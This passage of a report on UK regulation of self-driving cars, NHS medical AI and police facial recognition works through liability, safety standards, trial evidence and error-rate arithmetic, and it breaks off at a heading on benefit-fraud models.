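| The car's owner, as user-in-charge | Insurance, sobriety and any obviously dangerous fault in the car, but not its driving | No prosecution for careless or dangerous driving |
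| The insurer | The van driver's injuries, under an earlier Act of 2018 | Compensation, which the insurer can try to recover from the manufacturer |
| The self-driving entity | Whether the car still meets the safety standard | An order to fix the fault or compensate people, a fine, or loss of the authorisation |
| The transport secretary | Finding out whether anyone broke the rules | Demands for information, interviews and searches under warrant |
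| The inspector | Finding the cause | A report that may not give an opinion on blame |

Small changes to this scenario would change who is responsible. If the car had asked the owner to take over and she had slept through the whole warning period, she would be liable like any other driver for what happened next. If the car were a driverless taxi, its passengers would have no duty to drive, and its operator would be responsible for any delay in noticing the crash and sending help.

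Now suppose the self-driving entity knew from its own tests that the car often missed stationary vehicles in heavy rain, and left those results out of information it had to give the government. Withholding or falsifying safety information carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years here because the missing results would have shown a heightened risk of this kind of crash, and someone was seriously hurt.

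A company cannot go to prison, so the Act extends the basic information offence to individuals. Rules under the Act may require the company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. That person is guilty along with the company unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence is also guilty. If the company had disclosed everything and still failed to foresee the problem, it would face the regulatory penalties in the table but no charge under these sections. Its executives therefore have a strong personal reason to report bad test results.

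### What is in force in late 2026

None of this would apply yet to a crash in London, because the sections on authorisation, immunity, inspectors and safety information still need detailed regulations. The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full operation.

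One part of the law came into force early. Since 15 May 2026, the government has been able to grant permits that exempt automated passenger services from the usual taxi, private-hire and bus laws. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, the minister, Simon Lightwood (2026), promised independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement. A permit lasts at most five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. In *WMG professor comments on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services)*, Siddartha Khastgir (2026) welcomed the plan to start with shorter permits and extend them as confidence grows.

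The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires a company that wants to run a pilot with no safety driver to obtain a special order and a formal listing in addition to the permit. The order exempts the vehicle from rules such as the ban on leaving it unattended, and the listing recognises it as capable of driving itself safely. The applicant must submit a safety case and show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, so the Act's standard already applies to pilots in practice. Remote staff may advise the vehicle but not drive it. The company must report serious occurrences within 24 hours.

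So far London has only supervised services. On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars with a licensed driver at the wheel. Nordqvist reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026) that Transport for London had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. The cars run under ordinary private-hire licences, and the driver is legally responsible throughout. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), Popa found that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. Lyft's Freenow and the Chinese company Baidu have been testing in the borough of Brent since July, also with safety operators, and expect to carry the public in 2027.

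The government had promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026. Anonymous sources blamed Transport for London (TfL) for failing to produce the guidance companies needed, but Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, attributes the delay to disputes inside TfL, city politics and the limits of the technology.

The government cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service without the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL. If the authority does not answer a request within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats this as consent. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee complained that consent is TfL's only say over these services, and that TfL still had no date for publishing its guidance. The committee wants TfL to issue permits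 itself. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), it also wants TfL to be able to cap the number of vehicles, and the mayor is seeking more powers too. In a poll for the committee, 42 per cent of Londoners opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29 per cent supported them.

### How to measure a safe driver

The Department for Transport rejected applying the standard through a numerical target for authorisation, such as a crash rate compared with that of human drivers, mainly because fleets in Britain will be too small to produce the data.

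Simple arithmetic supports the decision. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles. If a fleet no safer than the average driver covered *n* miles, the chance that it would kill nobody would be about e^(−*n*/200 million), which falls below 5 per cent only when *n* passes 600 million. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than average. Fifteen cars that each covered 40,000 miles a year would take a thousand years to drive that far.

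Injuries are far more common than deaths, so injury rates can show sooner whether self-driving vehicles are safer than human drivers, but only after the vehicles are on the road. Someone must also decide which human drivers to compare the vehicles with, because crash rates differ between motorways and city streets. Police crash records are unreliable in some areas.

The department proposes to test behaviour instead. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and officials will look at evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to train as a driving examiner.

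The department reasons that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. That inference is plausible for people, because someone who does well in a 40-minute driving test can usually recognise a fire engine or a fallen tree, but software can drive smoothly for months and then fail at something any human would find easy. Behavioural tests therefore need to include many rare situations, and the annual monitoring will have to check whether good behaviour has led to fewer injuries.

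### Waymo's record

The best evidence on injuries comes from Waymo, an American company owned by Alphabet. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Earlier research on insurance claims, using data supplied by Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

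A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but British law requires a different comparison. Waymo's figures compare its cars with ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while the draft principles call for data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. There is no reliable figure for how often such careful drivers have injury crashes. If they had half as many as the average driver, Waymo's cars would still have 64 per cent fewer than the careful drivers. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if careful drivers had over 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the average driver.

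The London committee was not convinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's more complex streets. It also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there and who questioned the companies' safety claims. In addition, 270 million miles is too short a distance to show much about deaths, since American drivers would cause only about three over that distance.

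Injury figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

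None of the freeway incidents would worsen the 82 per cent figure. Yet driving into closed roadworks violates the first British principle, which covers temporary restrictions, and evading a police roadblock violates the eighth, which covers emergency services. A regulator needs both behavioural tests, which can detect faults like these before they injure anyone, and crash statistics, which can show whether the tests cover what matters.

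### American permits and British permission

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags rather than driving skill. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate them afterwards and order a recall.

Each state then decides who may operate driverless vehicles on its roads. California requires permits for testing, driverless operation and carrying paying passengers, while some other states require much less. Britain and California both require permission in advance, so they differ partly in timing and detail. In the more permissive states, a company can start a driverless service without showing any official how well its cars drive.

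Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week under these rules. Americans have gained a working service and a large body of evidence, which British officials now rely on. But the companies exposed other road users to the vehicles while gathering that evidence. Britain's planned system would require a company to show that its vehicles are safe before deploying them, and ministers could still suspend a fleet for the kind of behaviour that led to California's freeway ban.

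The two countries also differ in how severely they can punish false reports. In October 2023 a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. Under the British Act, a manager who knowingly allowed such a report could face up to five years in prison.

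### Vague, too low or too slow

Participants in the department's research found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and its 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition. The regulator has to predict how a vehicle will behave over millions of miles, and ten broad principles will not be enough for that. Defenders can answer that British courts have long judged careless driving against a competent and careful driver without defining one exactly, but a court judges one piece of driving after the event. Much will depend on the tests and pass marks that officials have yet to publish.

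Others think the standard is too low. When the previous government proposed it, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The department replies that careful drivers are already better than average, that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would depart from a planned United Nations regulation and delay the benefits. PACTS (2024), a road-safety advisory body, called the Act's standard a high bar. The objection still has force because, if Waymo's results hold up in Britain, a rival could injure several times as many people per mile as Waymo does and still match a careful human driver. By contrast, employers' ALARP duty does not end when they match a benchmark. The Act's second aim, that roads should be safer overall, gives ministers grounds to raise the standard later.

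Missing TfL guidance and the companies' own lack of readiness are holding driverless services back at least as much as the safety standard. A legal route to driverless pilots has existed since May 2026, but nobody in London has completed it. The complaint that Britain is too slow is still understandable, because Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 and it will take more than three years to come into full operation. If driverless cars do prevent most injury crashes, people will be hurt unnecessarily in the meantime. Pilots on British streets would also supply local evidence, which the American figures cannot.

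## Medical AI in the NHS

NHS staff already use AI every day to read scans and write up consultations, so British rules on medical AI have had more practical testing than those on driverless cars. Medical device law determines which products a company may sell for diagnosis or treatment. In England, makers of health software and the hospitals that use it must also follow two NHS safety standards, even if the software is not a medical device.

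Many AI note-takers fall under only the safety standards. A note-taker records a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and drafts a summary for the patient's record. The NHS calls these products ambient scribes or ambient voice technology.

### When software is a medical device

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's instructions, labels and advertising establish that purpose. Neither the software's technology nor its use in a hospital determines whether it is a medical device. The table gives some examples from the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026).

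| What the note-taker does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises the consultation for the doctor to check | No |
| Does the same, but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Suggests the standard code for a condition that someone named aloud | No |
| Offers "insights" that include possible diagnoses | Yes |
| Decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them itself | Yes |

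The first two products could run the same software. A maker cannot avoid the rules with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if its website or sales staff imply the opposite.

A device's risk class determines who checks it before sale. In Class I, the lowest, the maker declares that the device meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. From Class IIa upwards, an independent certifier called an approved body must examine the device. Software belongs in Class IIa if it gives a diagnosis by itself or supplies decisive information for one, such as a probability of disease that doctors rely on to choose a treatment. Software that monitors vital signs moves up to Class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. Most other software is Class I.

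A company can also sell a device in Great Britain with the European Union's CE mark, in which case a European certifier checks the device. The MHRA plans to rely more on foreign regulators, including the American Food and Drug Administration, according to Newsroom America's *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). This saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but it suits AI systems less well than simple instruments such as scalpels, because a tool that reads scans accurately in American hospitals may do worse with British scanners and patients. A hospital that buys such a tool still needs to check its performance locally.

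### The two NHS safety standards

DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 to the hospital, GP practice or other care provider that deploys it. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*.

Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer runs workshops where staff identify what could go wrong, then records each danger in a hazard log with its causes, risk score and controls. The log serves as evidence for the clinical safety case, which is the argument that the software is safe enough to use.

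The maker and the hospital write separate safety cases because they know different things. A maker can show that its note-taker transcribes accurately in tests, but only the hospital knows that its clinic rooms are noisy or that many of its patients speak through an interpreter. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says hospitals should obtain the maker's safety case, write their own and collect monitoring data independently of the maker.

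Unlike an offshore platform's safety case, neither document needs an outside body's acceptance before staff start using the software. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers in England, may examine how a hospital introduced a tool, but generally after it is in use.

### An omitted allergy

In an invented example, a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The allergy is not yet on her record, and the note-taker leaves it out of the summary. Months later another doctor reads the record and prescribes penicillin.

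The hospital's safety officer would score this hazard on the standards' risk matrix, which the *UK Core Hazard Log* reproduces. The matrix combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity to give a score from 1 to 5. An allergic reaction could kill one patient, so its severity is "major". The top level, "catastrophic", covers the deaths of several patients. A major hazard scores 2 if its likelihood is very low, 3 if low or medium, 4 if high and 5 if very high.

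| Controls in place | Likelihood of serious harm | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Major | 3 |
| The doctor reviews every note | Low | Major | 3 |
| The doctor reviews every note, the software prompts for allergies, and staff ask again before giving a drug | Very low | Major | 2 |

A score of 3 means the risk is undesirable and the hospital should try to reduce it. A score of 2 is acceptable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth, which is a looser test than the "gross disproportion" of ALARP. The doctor's review makes harm less likely but does not change the score, so the hospital needs more controls. The maker could add a prompt that searches the transcript for allergies and asks the doctor to confirm each one. This kind of check would not make the note-taker a medical device, judging by the MHRA's examples. The severity rating stays the same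 because the controls make a reaction less likely without making it milder.

In practice, risk scores can also change little after extra controls are added. The *Clinical Safety Case Report* for an NHS standard on personalised care plans lists 17 hazards. Thirteen scored an acceptable 2 at the start, and 14 did after extra controls.

The controls in the allergy example differ in strength. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* describes experts' concern about note-takers that compress the audio before transcribing it, removing sound the software treats as unimportant. If compression removes the patient's remark, the allergy will not be in the transcript and the prompt cannot find it. The doctor's memory and the repeat question to the patient do not depend on the recording.

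Suppose 2,000 patients a year mention a new allergy during recorded consultations, and the note-taking software omits 1 in 50, producing 40 faulty notes. If doctors correct nine out of ten, four will reach the patients' records. If doctors come to trust the software and correct only half, 20 will. The safety officer might reasonably rate the likelihood "low" in both cases, so the score would not show the fivefold increase.

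An ordinary audit could miss the increase too. If the hospital records 100,000 consultations a year, a random sample of 300 would very probably miss all 20 faulty notes. Auditors would do better to pick consultations about medicines and compare the notes with the recordings.

### What NHS trials have measured

Great Ormond Street Hospital led an evaluation of an AI note-taking tool in several kinds of NHS service in London. In results released in 2025, clinicians' direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5 per cent, while appointments became 8.2 per cent shorter. Emergency department staff saw 13.4 per cent more patients per shift. These are large gains in the use of time, but a safety officer also needs to know how often the notes omit something important and how often doctors notice the omissions.

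Imperial College London's TRICORDER trial tested a stethoscope that uses AI to detect signs of heart disease. Researchers randomly assigned 96 GP practices to receive the stethoscope and 109 to keep their usual equipment. Patients examined with it were 2.3 times as likely as similar patients elsewhere to be diagnosed with heart failure within a year. But doctors may have chosen it for patients they were already worried about, which would exaggerate its benefit.

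The comparison between the two groups of practices avoids that problem, and it found no significant increase in heart failure diagnoses. By the end of the year, about 70 per cent of the practices with the stethoscope had stopped using it or rarely used it. Even if a certifier approved such a device on good evidence of accuracy, patients would gain little if doctors stopped using it.

### The AI Airlock

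Device law assumes that a product will stay much the same after a certifier examines it once. The MHRA opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where current rules fail for AI. According to the MHRA (2025), four products took part in the pilot, including software for planning cancer treatment, a tool that monitors other AI systems in hospitals, and an assistant that answers doctors' clinical questions. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* records that one company, whose software predicts risk in patients with chronic lung disease, withdrew.

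A second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. Digital Health's *Seven AI tools selected for second phase of MHRA AI Airlock* (2025) lists their uses as taking notes, diagnosing cancer, detecting eye disease, summarising hospital stays and interpreting blood tests.

One problem was hallucination, in which a language model fabricates text. It can add a symptom the patient never mentioned, in the same fluent style as the rest of the note. To prevent this, the clinical assistant in the pilot looks up verified medical sources before it answers, and gives no answer if it finds too little information. This should reduce fabrication, but a model can still misread a correct source.

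The MHRA also held a workshop with companies, clinicians and other regulators on how products should explain their outputs. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, describes the discussion but does not adopt a formal policy. How a product explains its outputs can affect whether it counts as a medical device. Software that only supplies reference information may fall outside device law, because doctors still rely on their own knowledge. If a product recommends a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, doctors have to rely on the product, and the MHRA regulates it.

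After an AI note-taker is approved, its supplier may replace the language model inside it several times a year, and each replacement could introduce new errors. One solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the supplier states in advance what it will change, how it will test the new version and what results count as a pass. If a regulator or certifier approves the plan, the supplier can make those changes without a new approval each time.

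The second phase concluded that the pass marks in such plans should reflect what matters clinically. A plan that measured only overall accuracy, for example, would allow an update that raised a note-taker's accuracy from 97 to 98 per cent but made it omit more drug names than before.

Products in the second phase also began to do things beyond their original purpose when their makers had not built in limits. Hospitals therefore have to monitor what a product does as well as its accuracy. Accuracy is hard to monitor because a hospital may not learn for months that software missed a tumour. The phase ended with recommendations for guidance on change plans and performance monitoring.

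The MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but the companies ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The Airlock therefore provides better evidence about gaps in the rules than about the safety of the 11 participating products.

### The National Commission

The MHRA shared the Airlock's findings with the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group it had set up in September 2025. Two practising NHS doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, led the commission. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73 per cent of respondents did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*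 (2026). People who answer such calls are not a representative sample, but many of them know the rules from experience.

The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It mainly concluded that regulators should assess AI devices throughout their use, because the products change quickly and perform differently in different hospitals. It was also concerned that makers place many AI products in Class I themselves, which leaves others knowing little about the products' risks and benefits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device, outside checks on some products that now need only registration, and fines for makers that break the law.

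The commission also proposed staged authorisation, in which a few well-prepared hospitals could use a promising product early, under extra controls, while its maker gathered the evidence for full approval. The MHRA's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Patients in those hospitals would face more uncertainty than later patients, so the controls would have to catch errors that full approval might have prevented.

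The commission also recommended that contracts state which risks the maker controls and which the hospital controls, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a product is in use. NHS England describes legal liability for AI as largely uncharted, with few court cases to go by. If nobody can establish that the supplier is responsible, the NHS trust may have to pay.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and how they are classified, and a full timetable by spring 2027. The Airlock's third phase will focus on monitoring devices in use.

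Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. A manufacturer can still place a low-risk product in Class I without an outside check, and the recommendations that would restrict this are among those that need further consultation. The planned sandbox powers may help with early trials, but they do not determine what happens to a product afterwards.

### Note-takers and chatbots outside device law

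The MHRA's July guidance ended a safeguard. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* explains that NHS England had required suppliers to register their note-takers as Class I devices before joining its supplier list. The college opposed the change. Other doctors and patient advocates complained that clinicians would have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

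Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, defended the guidance in Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*. He said hospitals, suppliers and clinicians had asked which products medical device law covers, and that a clear answer would speed up the use of lower-risk tools and give clinicians more time with patients. Products that support diagnosis or treatment would remain subject to that law.

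Nobody outside the company examines a Class I device before sale, so the critics lost little there. The duties after sale matter more, because the maker of a medical device must monitor it in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. If a note-taker that is not classed as a device omits an allergy and the patient dies, device law does not require its maker to report the death. The hospital can report the incident through NHS systems, but it may not know that other hospitals have had the same fault.

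NHS England and the MHRA partly addressed this in a joint letter to NHS organisations, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). They asked boards to secure contractual rights to monitor an AI note-taker's performance and audit its supplier, including when the supplier updates the model. A hospital with good lawyers may get by contract much of the protection that device law would have given it, but a small GP practice has less bargaining power.

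Medical device law does not cover a general chatbot if its developer makes no medical claims for it, even when a patient describes chest pain to it or a doctor asks it for a diagnosis. NHS England warns that some staff use tools without their employer's approval. When they do, nobody has written a safety case for that use. Employers can forbid this and train their staff, and doctors remain professionally responsible for their decisions, but these safeguards do not help patients who ask a chatbot at home.

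The MHRA could regulate chatbots by what they do instead of what their makers claim. It would then have to decide whether a general model becomes a medical device whenever it answers a question about a rash, and if so, how its developer could test it for every illness. The current test is much easier to apply because inspectors can read a company's claims. In December 2025, the commission discussed AI products sold directly to the public, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes*. The consultation in 2027 will give the MHRA a chance to change which products count as medical devices.

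### Missing paperwork and small suppliers

Compliance with the two mandatory NHS standards is patchy. In 2025, researchers who had sent freedom-of-information requests to NHS organisations reported that most of the digital tools in use lacked full assurance under the standards. That June, NHS England also warned providers about note-takers that did not meet its requirements. If a tool has no safety case, the hospital may never have considered a hazard such as the omitted allergy, though the tool is not necessarily dangerous.

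A shortage of expertise is one likely cause. A single GP practice may have nobody qualified to do the work, and NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* suggests that such a practice ask its local network or commissioning body for help. NHS England also offers training and is preparing templates for hazard logs and safety cases. Templates save time, but a practice that copies one without thinking about its own patients will repeat the mistake made in the Nimrod safety case.

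Small suppliers also complain that compliance costs are harder for them to bear. A start-up with six employees needs a clinical safety officer, a safety case, security certificates and perhaps an approved body's certificate before its first large NHS contract, while a large company can spread the same costs over hundreds of customers. But a missed allergy is just as dangerous when the supplier is small, so removing duplicated work is a better remedy than lowering the requirements. NHS England's list of note-taker suppliers removes some of this duplication by keeping each company's evidence in one place. However, the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

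A national review of both standards is under way, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Shorter requirements for low-risk tools would help small suppliers and might also improve compliance, because safety officers would have more time for products that can seriously harm a patient.

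## Police facial recognition and automated public decisions

Police may stop a man because software mistook him for somebody else, or a family may wait for a benefit payment while officials investigate an unfounded suspicion of fraud. These errors infringe people's rights without injuring anyone, so HSE's risk limits and NHS hazard scores do not cover them. Britain deals with them mainly through human rights, equality and data protection law, which people usually have to enforce after the event.

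A system can also infringe rights without making an error. Unlike a self-driving car, which hurts nobody if it works perfectly, a facial recognition camera scans everyone who passes even when it makes no mistakes. So however accurate the software becomes, courts and ministers still have to decide whether catching wanted people justifies scanning everyone else.

### How police match faces

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for other faces. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a match only if the score reaches a threshold the operator has set. With a lower threshold, the software finds more wanted people but also flags more people by mistake. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a threshold of 0.64 for London's live cameras. The score measures only how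 similar two sets of numbers are, so this threshold doesn't mean that a match is 64 per cent likely to be right.

British police use the technology in three ways.

- Live: cameras, often on a van, compare passers-by with a watchlist, which in London usually holds 17,000 to 18,500 people. If the software raises an alert, an officer decides whether to stop the person.
- Retrospective: after a crime, officers search police photographs for a face from CCTV or a phone, and the software lists the most similar ones.
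- Operator-initiated: an officer photographs someone in order to check who they are.

POST, Parliament's science and technology briefing office, reports that live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and that police ran 252,798 retrospective searches.

### The Bridges case and its successor

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in, once while he was shopping in Cardiff and once at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and its data protection assessment was inadequate. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race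 or sex, as the equality duty on public bodies requires. The software's maker had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the force of its duty.

The court did not rule that scanning crowds was disproportionate, so police could fix much of the problem by writing better rules. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) adopted a revised policy in September 2024. It permits live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be present. Each deployment needs authorisation and a written proportionality assessment.

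Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, walked past a camera near London Bridge in February 2024. The software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) records that officers questioned him, told him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

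On 21 April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The judges found that the policy constrained officers enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had not argued that it was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty, and Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges also declined to consider evidence on how well the technology works, so in safety-case terms they checked that the Met had adequate procedures but not whether those procedures keep errors low.

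### What an alert is worth

The Met's records for January to August 2026 show that, in total, 240 live facial recognition deployments scanned about 4.0 million faces and produced 2,372 alerts. Officers confirmed 13 of these alerts as false, which is one confirmed false alert for about every 308,000 faces or every 182 alerts. They left a few dozen others unconfirmed. If all of those were also false, about 2 per cent of alerts would have been false.

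The Met usually publicises its false-alert rate per face scanned, such as the 0.0003 per cent in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past (the base rate). The table applies the Met's false-alert rate to a million faces. The first row uses the 2026 records, and the other rows are invented.

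| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| London in 2026: a true alert for about 1 face in 1,700 | 590 | 3 | About 1 in 180 |
| A true alert for 1 face in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | About 1 in 4 |
| A true alert for 1 face in a million | 1 | 3 | About 3 in 4 |
| London's base rate, with a threshold so low that false alerts rise a hundredfold | 590 | 325 | About 1 in 3 |

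The software is equally accurate in the first three rows, yet an alert goes from being almost certainly right to probably wrong. Something similar may have happened on the railways. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology. At the Met's error rate, they should have expected one or two false alerts, so the software may have performed normally in a place where few people on the watchlist passed.

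A true alert does not always mean that the person has done something wrong. In the year to September 2025, 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts were true, but they led to only 962 arrests. Watchlists include people who are not in custody but must follow certain conditions. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026 and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. Police may have good reason to check such people, but the false-alert rate does not measure the intrusion on the other 79.

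Police facial recognition has substantial benefits. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports more than 1,400 arrests in total, with over 1,000 people charged or cautioned. More than a quarter of the year's arrests involved violence against women and girls. The Home Office also credits fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests over six months, and says overall crime there fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the year before. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas without cameras.

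### Error rates by ethnic group

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software the Met and South Wales Police used. Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the laboratory, told MPs that bias against Black people appeared when the software ran at "low and easy thresholds", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. He believed the police did not use such settings.

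Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That depends on the ethnicity of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were Black. The Met's deployment records estimate the number of passers-by but not their ethnicity, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion. A watchlist with a disproportionate number of Black people could also contribute to the imbalance, even if the software is unbiased, because Black passers-by would have more chances of resembling somebody on it.

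The laboratory found a far larger disparity in the retrospective search tool for the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, or how often a search for someone not in the database returns a match. The AI Incident Database reproduces the results for one of the tool's lower thresholds.

| Person in the search image | False positive rate | Wrong results per 10,000 such searches |
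|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

An officer has to examine each result, so a false match does not automatically lead to an arrest. But innocent Black women were far more likely than innocent white people to come up as possible suspects, and officers might not reject every false match.

The police had known about the bias for more than a year before the Home Office admitted it in December 2025. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that forces got a corrective measure overturned because it produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias, despite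 its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police software has no equivalent of the MHRA's incident reports for medical devices.

The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in tests. Forces can start using it in 2027.

### The planned police law

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate on facial recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) had promised a response within 12 weeks of closing in February, so the announcement came about six months late. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the rules will apply to the police and other public bodies, and will cover facial recognition and similar technologies.

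A new watchdog would take over the work of existing oversight bodies and could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if it broke the rules. Police technologies would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code would set standards for every force, and a separate one would cover shops and other businesses.

These proposals would address the main failures in the Police National Database case, provided that the watchdog receives test results promptly and has staff who understand them. The proposed limit on live scanning looks weaker, because it requires only that police believe wanted people "could be present in an area". With about 18,000 names on the watchlist, that could describe almost any busy street in London. A stricter rule would require evidence that enough wanted people are likely to pass to justify scanning everyone else.

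The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked how Parliament would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). On 17 November he was still waiting for ministers to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. Eight days later, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened its own inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). Until the bill passes, police can continue to expand facial recognition under their own policies, and the government has already paid to triple the number of camera vans.

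### Models that flag benefit claims

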